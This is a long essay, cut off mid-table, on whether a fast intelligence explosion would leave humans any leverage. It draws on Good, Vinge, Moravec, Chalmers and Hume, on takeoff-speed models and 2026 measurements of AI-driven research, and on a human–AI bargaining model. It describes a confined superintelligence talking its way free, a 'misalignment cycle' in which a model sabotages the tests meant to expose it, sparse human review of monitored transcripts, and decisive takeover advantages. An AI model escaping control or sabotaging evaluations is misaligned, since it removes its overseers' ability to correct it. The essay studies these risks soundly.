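# Would a rapid intelligence explosion leave room for humanity?

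## The claim and where it comes from

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, so that capability rises far above the human level in a short time. It would produce a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Writers have argued since the late 1950s about what would happen to humans afterwards. A recurring pessimistic answer is that if machines passed human ability quickly and by a wide margin, humans would have nothing to bargain with, and the machines would have no reason to make room for them.

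In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines three levels of machine intelligence relative to humans. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so his argument does not depend on whether the machine is conscious or "really" understands anything. This measure also suits the question of whether humanity would have room, since a machine with no inner life could still outcompete people for everything they live on.

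The argument is about posthuman entities, beings far more capable than humans. They include AI systems, uploads (human minds that run on computers after a scan or gradual replacement of the brain), and humans with radically enhanced brains. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. One was computers alone, and the other three involved people: large networks together with their users, intimate human-computer interfaces, and biological improvement of the human intellect.

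The distinction matters because a descendant of human beings might keep human sympathies. Chalmers thinks extended or emulated humans would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from, which may make the risks smaller, although emulations might come to care more for other emulations than for anyone else. Vinge once hoped for something similar but changed his mind. He reasoned that millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly, so a creature built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person. Both are guessing, but there is more reason to doubt that uploads would be indifferent to humans than that AI systems would be.

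Humans would hope for accommodation from such entities, meaning that the stronger party leaves them alive with enough resources and freedom to live acceptable lives. This is a modest standard, since it doesn't require humans to run the world, own most of it, or understand what goes on in it.

### The argument in five premises

Nobody in the older literature lays the argument out in exactly this form, but the pieces fit together as follows.

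1. The transition is fast, and the gap it opens is wide.
2. Humans then lose their leverage, meaning whatever they could withhold from the stronger party or make it lose.
3. Self-interest therefore gives the stronger party no lasting reason to trade with humans or to spare them.
4. The stronger party does not care about humans by default. It gives their welfare no weight for its own sake.
5. The stronger party has a use for what humans need, such as land, energy and matter.

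Therefore the stronger party does not accommodate humans.

The last three premises support the conclusion directly. A powerful party might spare a weaker one because it benefits from doing so or because it cares about the weaker party, and premises 3 and 4 rule out those two motives. The argument also needs premise 5 to supply a reason to do harm, since an indifferent superintelligence with no use for the Earth could simply ignore its inhabitants. The claims about speed and lost leverage support the conclusion indirectly, through the claim about self-interest.

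The claim also rests on an unstated assumption that no powerful member of the stronger party takes the humans' side. If there were many posthuman entities and one of them cared about humans, humans would have a protector with its own leverage. Chalmers makes the related point that other AI+ systems may be able to restrain a single system determined to build ever greater successors, unless that system comes first.

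Two responses dominate the debate. The first is value alignment, the project of making an AI's goals agree with human values or interests, which denies premise 4. If it succeeds and the AI continues to care about humans, they could do well even with no leverage. The second is that capability will rise slowly enough for humans to keep a place, or that people should make it do so. This either denies premise 1 or accepts that a wide gap will open eventually and delays the point at which premise 2 becomes true. Delay is the weaker response because its value depends on what people do with the time. Critics can also reject premise 3 by arguing that trade or law would bind even a much stronger party, or premise 5 by arguing that the new entities would find what they want elsewhere.

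### From Good to Chalmers

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) described both an intelligence explosion and the alignment response to it. He wrote that an "explosion" would follow once a sufficiently good machine was put to work designing a better one. The result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so he thought the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings."

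His better-known paper (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, gives the standard definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. That machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

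People often leave out that condition when they quote the passage, a complaint made in a Gizmodo article, and Chalmers's own quotation ends just before it. The condition is peculiar because Good supposes that the machine will tell humans how to control it, rather than that they will know how themselves. Human safety then depends from the start on the machine's goodwill, without any human leverage over it. Good was not pessimistic about this, at least in print. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

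Vinge quoted the passage, including its condition, and objected that Good did not take the argument far enough. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Vinge expected the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of "the human era" shortly after that. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The end of the human era meant, for him, that humans would stop driving events and existing models of the world would no longer apply. He listed physical extinction as one possibility among several.

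Vinge spends much of his essay arguing that the ways humans might try to stay in control would fail. He compares a confined machine to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. The prisoner would have ten years to think in about five of the jailers' minutes, and would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happens to set him free. Vinge expects built-in rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. He expects bans to fail for the same reason. The military and economic advantages are so large that a country which forbids the technology only ensures that someone else gets it first.

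These arguments rest on plausibility, and they vary in strength. The prisoner story assumes a prisoner who wants to leave, but a machine that is docile in Good's sense would not want to. The argument about competition seems to me stronger in one respect, because it requires assumptions only about what the machines' makers want.

 

Vinge also recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would have your superiors treat you. He found the idea wonderful but could not say why anyone would follow it, since "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate." This difficulty is a small example of premise 3. A being at the top gains nothing obvious from kindness to those below it, unless it suspects that something is above it too.

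The mechanism behind premise 5 comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought it to a wide readership in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which quotes at length from Moravec's book *Robot*. Moravec starts with the biological claim that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." He writes that when the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern placental mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years because they had slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems.

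He then argues that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond human reach. Humans would die out because they could no longer afford the necessities of life, without anyone attacking them or giving them much thought.

The biological analogy is loose, and Moravec himself notes the main difference, which is that marsupials had no government. Human governments could tax robot industries to support people "in high style," perhaps for a long while. But that support would last only as long as humans, or institutions loyal to them, kept enough leverage over those industries to enforce the tax.

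Not all of Moravec's accounts end with machines displacing humans. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991), machines become able to replace humans "in every essential task", and production then moves out to the greater resources of the solar system. The Earth becomes a nature preserve, subsidized from space. Premise 5 fails in this scenario, or at least weakens, because the machines find better supplies elsewhere. It remains unclear why anyone would pay the subsidy.

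In his 1991 essay, Moravec expects robots to improve in stages of about a decade each from 2000 onwards, reaching human-like reasoning in the 2030s and surpassing people after 2050. In his account, superior competitors emerge over half a century, without an explosion, so the loss of leverage in premise 2 does not strictly depend on the speed in premise 1.

Joy's article contains an even slower version, in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which Joy found in a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Joy, who calls Kaczynski's actions murderous, says he saw some merit in the reasoning. In the passage, people hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better. As society grows more complex, people become unable to make the decisions themselves, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide." This happens without the machines seizing power or humans voting to surrender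 it. Writers now call this kind of process, in which humans lose influence through many small steps, gradual disempowerment.

The same article contains an early version of the gradualist reply. Joy took his worries to his friend Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, and asked about Kurzweil's vision of humans merging with robots. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That reply alone doesn't resolve the worry, because Kaczynski's passage also describes people getting used to things.

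Moravec was not alarmed. A review of *Robot* in The Futurist (1999) quotes him calling intelligent machines "children of our minds" that would share human goals and values, and reports that he saw them as humanity's evolutionary heirs. One can accept his forecast and share either his calm or Joy's dread. Chalmers says that replacing humans entirely would plausibly be bad from a human standpoint, but that someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity could argue that it would be good from a neutral one. Whether posthuman entities would accommodate humans is a separate question from whether the universe would be better if they did not.

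Chalmers's main contribution to the argument is to show that it doesn't require machines to be hostile. If a machine values scientific progress and is merely neutral about human existence, he writes, "we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run." If it values humans only as one case of conscious or intelligent life, their chances are "at best unclear." He adds later that humans and embodied AI systems may compete for space and energy. The first conclusion depends on this point, because a neutral system with no competing use for the planet would have no reason to disturb it.

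Chalmers also answers the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers replies that a far more powerful system with sufficiently different values would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants. He sees four possible outcomes for people: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration.

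### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

Chalmers's remark about ants has a precedent in Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). In its third section, *Of Justice*, Hume asks readers to imagine a rational species that lives among humans but is so much weaker in body and mind that it can never resist or make humans "feel the effects of their resentment." Humans are the strong party in this example. Hume used it to argue that justice, by which he mainly meant the rules of property and promise-keeping, exists only because it is useful to those who observe it.

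Hume concludes that the laws of humanity would bind people to give the imaginary creatures "gentle usage," but that justice would not restrain how people treated them. The creatures could hold no property against their masters, who would lose nothing by taking it: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Hume thinks society supposes a degree of equality, so such unequal parties could be related only by command and obedience. Annette Baier's commentary *Hume on Resentment* shows how uncomfortable the case is. The creatures are rational enough to obey, to hand things over and to resent their position, yet they neither take part in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them.

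This is the classical statement of the step from premise 2 to premise 3. The weak creatures are only one of a series of thought experiments, and people usually overlook the others. In another, nature provides everything in such abundance that nobody has any reason to take what someone else is using. In a third, every person cares as much for others as for himself. Justice disappears in these cases too, but harmlessly, because nobody needs its protection. In the present argument, abundance would make premise 5 false and universal benevolence would make premise 4 false. Humans facing a superintelligence would be in Hume's bad case only if power were very unequal and there were neither abundance nor universal benevolence.

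Hume's own examples of real inequality suggest different outcomes for the weaker party. He thinks the relation between humans and animals plainly fits the description. European colonisers, he says, were tempted to imagine themselves in that relation to the peoples of the Americas, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity." Hume expected the strong to treat the weak gently, but the colonisers' belief in their own superiority was enough to prevent this. In many nations, he writes, men acting together have the bodily force to keep women in something like slavery, but women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" by charm and social skill, and so come to share in the rights of society. Even if his explanation is wrong, the example shows that a group can have leverage without strength when the strong are divided.

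### Killed, disempowered, or worse off

People who discuss this argument often conflate three conclusions: that humans would be dead, that they would have lost power, and that they would be worse off than they were before advanced AI existed.

The three outcomes require different premises. Loss of power follows from premise 2 almost by definition, whatever the stronger party's motives. Alignment therefore does not prevent it, since a superintelligence that cared deeply about humans could look after them very well and still be able to override any decision they made. For that loss to leave humans worse off, the stronger party must also take or spoil some of what they had. For them to end up dead, it must take nearly everything they need or decide that killing them is worth the effort. Humans could also be worse off without losing power. Chalmers mentions that life in the middle of an intelligence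 explosion might be bad because of constant competition and instability, or because intellectual work seemed pointless.

The futures in this older literature fall in different places on the three scales. Kaczynski's passage considers a future in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and, if soft-hearted, keeps everyone else healthy and occupied, like domestic animals. In Vinge's most hopeful picture, some humans become superhuman, and the rest are treated kindly and perhaps given the appearance of being in charge.

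| Future | Do humans live? | Do they hold power? | Compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free market among robot industries (Moravec, in Joy) | No | No | Worse |
| Taxed robot industries (Moravec, in Joy) | Yes | Yes, through government, while it lasts | Materially better |
| Earth as a nature preserve (Moravec) | Yes | On Earth at most | Unclear |
| Soft-hearted elite (Kaczynski, in Joy) | Yes | Only the elite | Comfortable, not free |
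| Unaltered humans in the best case (Vinge) | Yes | In appearance | Probably better |

Failure of accommodation, the conclusion of the five premises, is not the same as any one of the three. Killing people rules out accommodation, but taking their power does not if they keep the means and the freedom to live acceptable lives. A fall below the pre-AI baseline need not rule it out either, since people who were very well off could lose a good deal and still live acceptably. The soft-hearted elite is harder to classify. Its subjects have food, health and hobbies, and whether it accommodates them depends on how much freedom an acceptable life requires.

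## How fast the transition could be

The argument's first premise makes two claims, that the transition is fast and that it opens a wide gap. Writers call the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff", and they measure its speed in two ways.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies the transition, which he calls a takeoff, by how long it takes. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. During a fast takeoff, people could rely only on what they had prepared beforehand. A slow one would leave time to found new institutions and try them out.

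Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measures takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has had. Christiano's slow takeoff would usually count as moderate on Bostrom's scale, so people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow" may expect much the same dates.

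Christiano's test depends on whether weaker AI transforms the economy before superintelligence arrives. If an acceleration stayed inside AI companies until late, it would barely raise world output at first, and it would count as fast once it reached everyone else.

Neither measure determines how wide the final gap will be or how many parties will end up ahead. Moravec expected machines to overtake humans over half a century, so a slow rise can end in a wide gap. A quick rise could stop at a low ceiling. Many companies and countries could also rise together, at any speed, in which case none would dominate the rest.

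### The software feedback loop

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in AI software from loops in chip technology and chip production. Recent work concentrates on the software loop because it is the fastest of the three. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, but producing better chips requires factories that take years to build.

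A standard model of the software loop comes from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it accomplishes with a given amount of computing power ("compute"), and let E stand for research effort. Then

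dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. Doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, which is less than two if λ is below 1. This can happen, for instance, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that a team of fixed size can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

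Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, progress speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI systems do all the work. Researchers often express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, where progress accelerates if r is above 1.

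Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and let the first doubling of efficiency take four months. That doubling also doubles the AI workforce, which makes research about 1.52 times as fast. But ideas have become harder to find, which divides the pace by about 1.41. The net effect is a pace 1.07 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. With β = 0.75 the harder ideas divide the pace by 1.68, which outweighs the larger workforce, and the next doubling takes about 11% more time. Over ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the differences add up:

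| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | About 7% shorter | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | About 11% longer | 10.2 months | 67 months |

The accelerating case is less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests, because efficiency would have to grow ten-billion-fold, which would take about four and a half years, for the pace to rise tenfold. The formula must fail at some point, since it implies infinitely many doublings in the first five years. Physical limits might well stop progress long before the pace had risen tenfold.

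Chan and colleagues use numbers that imply faster acceleration. They average estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and they start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 24% less time than the last. The pace rises tenfold within about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This requires only about a 360-fold gain in efficiency. The pace therefore depends on the size of the difference between λ and β as well as its sign.

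These inputs may be unreliable. A λ above 1 means that doubling a research team more than doubles its rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with the duplicated work that Chan and colleagues list among the frictions. They also point out that computing power grew quickly during the years the data cover, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which tends to make them too low. The central estimates of r in the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes a loop that fades out.

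The possible AI research workforce is very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of human research work. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, while frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

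### Obstacles to an explosion

Chalmers claimed only that an explosion will happen "absent defeaters", and he sorted the possible defeaters into three classes. Structural obstacles lie in intelligence itself, since there may be little room above the human level, or each gain may lead to a smaller one. Correlation obstacles arise if skill at designing AI doesn't bring other abilities with it. Manifestation obstacles, such as war, a shortage of resources, or a lack of motivation to continue, prevent an explosion that would otherwise be possible.

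In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes Chalmers's assumption that a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at designing its successor. He argues that good ideas usually get harder to find. One of his examples is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that sustaining it took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement in performance, as in chess.

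The chip figures are weaker evidence against a software loop than they appear. They cover about twenty doublings of density, so on average each doubling raised the number of researchers required by about 15%. In the software loop, a doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Diminishing returns stop the loop only if they outweigh what these extra researchers add, so showing that returns diminish isn't enough. However, the comparison is too favourable to the software loop because, as Chan and colleagues note, Bloom's measure of research effort includes spending on equipment as well as labour, while a loop driven by software alone relies on roughly the same stock of computers.

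Thorstad's observation about linear improvement fits current AI fairly well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by a roughly constant number of points each time training compute grows by a given factor. If gains in efficiency count the same as extra compute, the paper's estimate implies that a 360-fold gain would add about 38 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, are 16 points apart. A rise of 38 points in 17 months would be hard to adapt to, but nobody knows how many points separate a human expert from a superintelligence.

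The formula also leaves out every input except AI labour. The most important omission may be compute for experiments, which took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Larger training runs may require proportionally larger experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that, if they do, software alone could not produce an explosion. If researchers can instead learn what works at large scale from small experiments, this limit mostly disappears. The existing data are not enough to determine which is true.

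Some discoveries also pay off only in very large training runs. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms raise capability until they outstrip the available compute, then add nothing until compute grows. A training run can take three months or more, although developers can improve a finished model in other ways in the meantime. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. AI systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, but biology still needs slow laboratory work.

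Any step that AI cannot speed up limits the whole process, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a job has two stages that each take half the time, making one of them instantaneous only doubles the speed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to argue that as AI takes over more of the work, the remaining steps that rely on human judgment account for more of the delay, so companies have a stronger commercial reason to remove them. The paper quotes a report from Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Eliminating the wait would make those sessions up to five times as fast.

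Correlation obstacles may be more serious for the argument about humanity's place. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Progress could accelerate only in the narrow ones, with AI improving quickly at mathematics and software but slowly at messier work. Such systems might be very dangerous at hacking, but they would not have opened the general gap that the first premise requires. But narrow progress could become broad if it produced, for example, a method that let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings.

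Manifestation obstacles, which stop people or AI systems from building more capable AI even though they could, have already appeared on a small scale. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments or companies could also deliberately slow development.

Robin Hanson raised a different kind of objection in his 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He doubted that a single project could race ahead of everyone else, though he accepted that growth could become extremely fast. In an article published the same year, he extrapolated from the earlier transitions to farming and industry and suggested that the world economy's doubling time could fall to between a week and a month.

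Yudkowsky thought a small team might find a few key insights, after which its AI could rewrite its own design and each improvement would help with the next. He considered the history of farming and industry a poor guide because neither had involved redesigning human minds. Hanson replied that useful intelligence consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge, which no small team could assemble alone. He added that innovators trade with one another and their ideas leak.

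The leading AI systems have since needed enormous amounts of data and investment, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, much as Hanson would have predicted. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. Both men could be partly right if AI advances very quickly without any single project dominating.

### Measurements up to November 2026

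Anthropic rates its work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues report from these ratings that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans still provide high-level supervision for work that Claude leads, and Anthropic found no category of work in which Claude operated fully autonomously. The ratings warrant some caution because the company used its own models to make them.

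By November 2026 Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. The software developer Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August.

These figures measure how much companies use AI in research, not how fast research advances. A company can produce far more code without improving its models nearly as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) notes a common view that AI agents working alone have so far made only the easiest improvements. If that is right, their contribution may shrink as those run out.

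There is less evidence about the pace itself. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems, published an independent assessment of the company. According to a summary by Pistillo and colleagues, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that its internal AI systems were probably contributing to this. Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI."

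The November assessment is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it falls well short of showing an intelligence explosion. It covers well-specified tasks, where AI systems do best, and a one-time doubling in the pace of research is compatible with a feedback loop that soon levels off.

An earlier speed-up has less to do with AI systems doing AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take human experts, used to double every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. In January 2025, AI systems still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code, so the faster trend began before they were doing much of the research.

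Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the loop directly. They look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress in AI keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. Whether this happens depends on the product of three quantities:

1. how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, which they put at about 1 (a 1% increase in effort brings a 1% improvement);
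2. how much each additional point on the capabilities index raises research effort;
3. how many points each improvement in algorithms adds, which they put at about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

The product has to exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each new point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that engineers' productivity has actually risen 9% for each point on the index. Early in 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. By 2026, after the index had risen 16 points, engineers whom Anthropic surveyed reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point. At the 15% per point needed for the loop to sustain itself, the gain would have been about ninefold. The reported gain is probably too high, since engineers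 were judging their own productivity, so the loop has apparently fallen well short of sustaining itself over this period. But an average over a year or more is weak evidence about the latest models, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The result is best read as evidence against a self-sustaining loop in the recent past.

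Visible acceleration could be an unreliable sign that AI self-improvement has begun to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research much as epidemiologists model an outbreak, with a reproduction number that compares how strongly AI improvements speed up further research with the growing difficulty of that research. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of systems to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices faster progress. It can also stay below 1 while progress is rapid for other reasons, such as more computing power.

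Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a standard measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. The survey is now old for this field. Clark's forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion, because β may exceed λ, in which case full automation would not accelerate progress.

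### Why speed would matter

A fast transition would leave fewer chances to correct errors. Suppose a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model and takes three months to understand it. If progress has become ten times as fast, its newest models will have advanced in that time by as much as they would in two and a half years at today's pace, and the flawed model may have helped to build them. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle," in which a system with goals its developers did not intend influences the training of its successor or sabotages the tests that would expose it, and each generation is more capable than the last.

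Human checking of AI activity is already sparse. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. AI systems could make up for some of the lost time by speeding up safety research and helping with the checking, but this depends on people being able to trust the systems that do the checking.

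A fast transition could also produce a single leader with no rival to balance it. Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He reasoned that if takeoff lasts days, one project will probably complete it before the next begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time.

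A lead in AI capability can grow even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month delay would correspond to more than three years of progress at today's pace. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that superintelligence would probably bring a decisive military advantage. Chan and colleagues claim more cautiously that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and add that the prospect alone might tempt its rivals to strike first.

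The leader's advantage could be temporary. If the leader reached a ceiling, the follower would catch up, and the leaks Hanson describes would let it do so sooner. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, which a company or government might hesitate to do. A single leader matters for humanity's prospects because no rival could protect people from it.

Institutions may also react too late. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The faster pace would matter because human thought and official procedures would not speed up to match. They compare this to a century of ordinary change in which everyone is awake for only an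 hour and forty minutes a day.

The speed of the transition matters more in some fields than in others. In computer security, AI can speed up both attack and defence. In biology, it could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to others one by one. Rapid shifts in power can also break agreements before courts or governments have time to enforce them.

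## What gives humans a bargaining position

A fast transition would leave people little time to use whatever leverage they still had. The argument's second premise is about how much leverage they would have. Hume's imaginary creatures had none, so they kept only what their masters allowed them. Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, offers a way to work out how much leverage a weaker party needs.

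### How a bargain divides the gains

Suppose a fisherman catches $30 worth of fish a day from the shore. Someone arrives with a boat, which earns its owner $10 a day. If the two worked together, they would earn $100 a day, $60 more than they earn apart. Any split that gives the fisherman more than $30 and the boat owner more than $10 leaves both better off.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting which split they would choose. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. The rule predicts that they will choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over those points. When they are dividing money, this means sharing the extra $60 equally, so the fisherman gets $60 and the boat owner $40. A later version of the rule allows for unequal bargaining power, since one party may be more patient or quicker to act. If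 the boat owner has 80% of the bargaining power, the fisherman gets $12 of the extra $60, for a total of $42.

He is still better off than before the boat came. But suppose the boat, fishing alone, would take all the fish he used to catch. Without an agreement, he would now earn nothing and the boat owner would earn $40. Cooperation still adds $60, and his 20% share is still $12, and that is now his whole income. He used to earn $30, but he accepts $12 because the alternative is nothing. Nobody has attacked him or broken a promise, and the agreement wastes nothing. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, and the boat's arrival has lowered his.

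The fisherman's original $30 corresponds to humanity's pre-AI baseline. The example shows that even a voluntary, peaceful arrangement with AI could leave humanity below that baseline, which people often assume is impossible.

### A model of humans and AI

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this theory to humans and AI. "Mutualism" is biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners. In the model, the human population and the AI population share one unit of resources. The model applies as long as each population can affect how the other fares and the AI behaves as if it pursues goals. It doesn't require literal negotiation or an AI with an inner life.

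| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| x | The share of resources that humans get; the AI gets the rest |
| κ | The AI's capability: how much it achieves, by its own goals, per unit of resources |
| θ | The AI's independence: the share of its full output that it could produce with no human contribution |
| x̄ | The smallest human share that keeps human labour and institutions productive |
| s | How productive resources are in human hands (1 before AI, higher afterwards) |
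| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, between 0 and 1 |

The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), which rises towards 1 as humans get more, with each extra unit adding less than the last. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. If bargaining fails, they get (1 − δ) times this baseline.

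The model also has a parameter for care, the weight the AI gives to human welfare as an end in itself. This parameter is zero in the results on exchange, so the AI gives humans resources only in exchange for what they supply.

Such an AI can make a deal or do without humans. If it makes a deal that gives humans at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). If it does without them, it keeps all the resources but produces only κθ. The deal is better for the AI only if 1 − x is greater than θ, which means that x must be less than 1 − θ. The AI will therefore never give humans a larger share of the resources than the fraction of its output that depends on them. Let x_h be the share that humans need to match their baseline. Both sides can then come out ahead only if

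θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. A more capable AI gains more from human help, but it can also do proportionally more without that help. Greater capability weakens exchange only if it also makes the AI less dependent on humans.

If s = 5, resources held by humans are five times as productive as they were before AI, so humans need a share of 0.2 to match the baseline. If x̄ is 0.05, it is too small to affect the condition.

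| Independence θ | The AI gains from any human share below | Human payoff at that share | Against the baseline of 0.632 |
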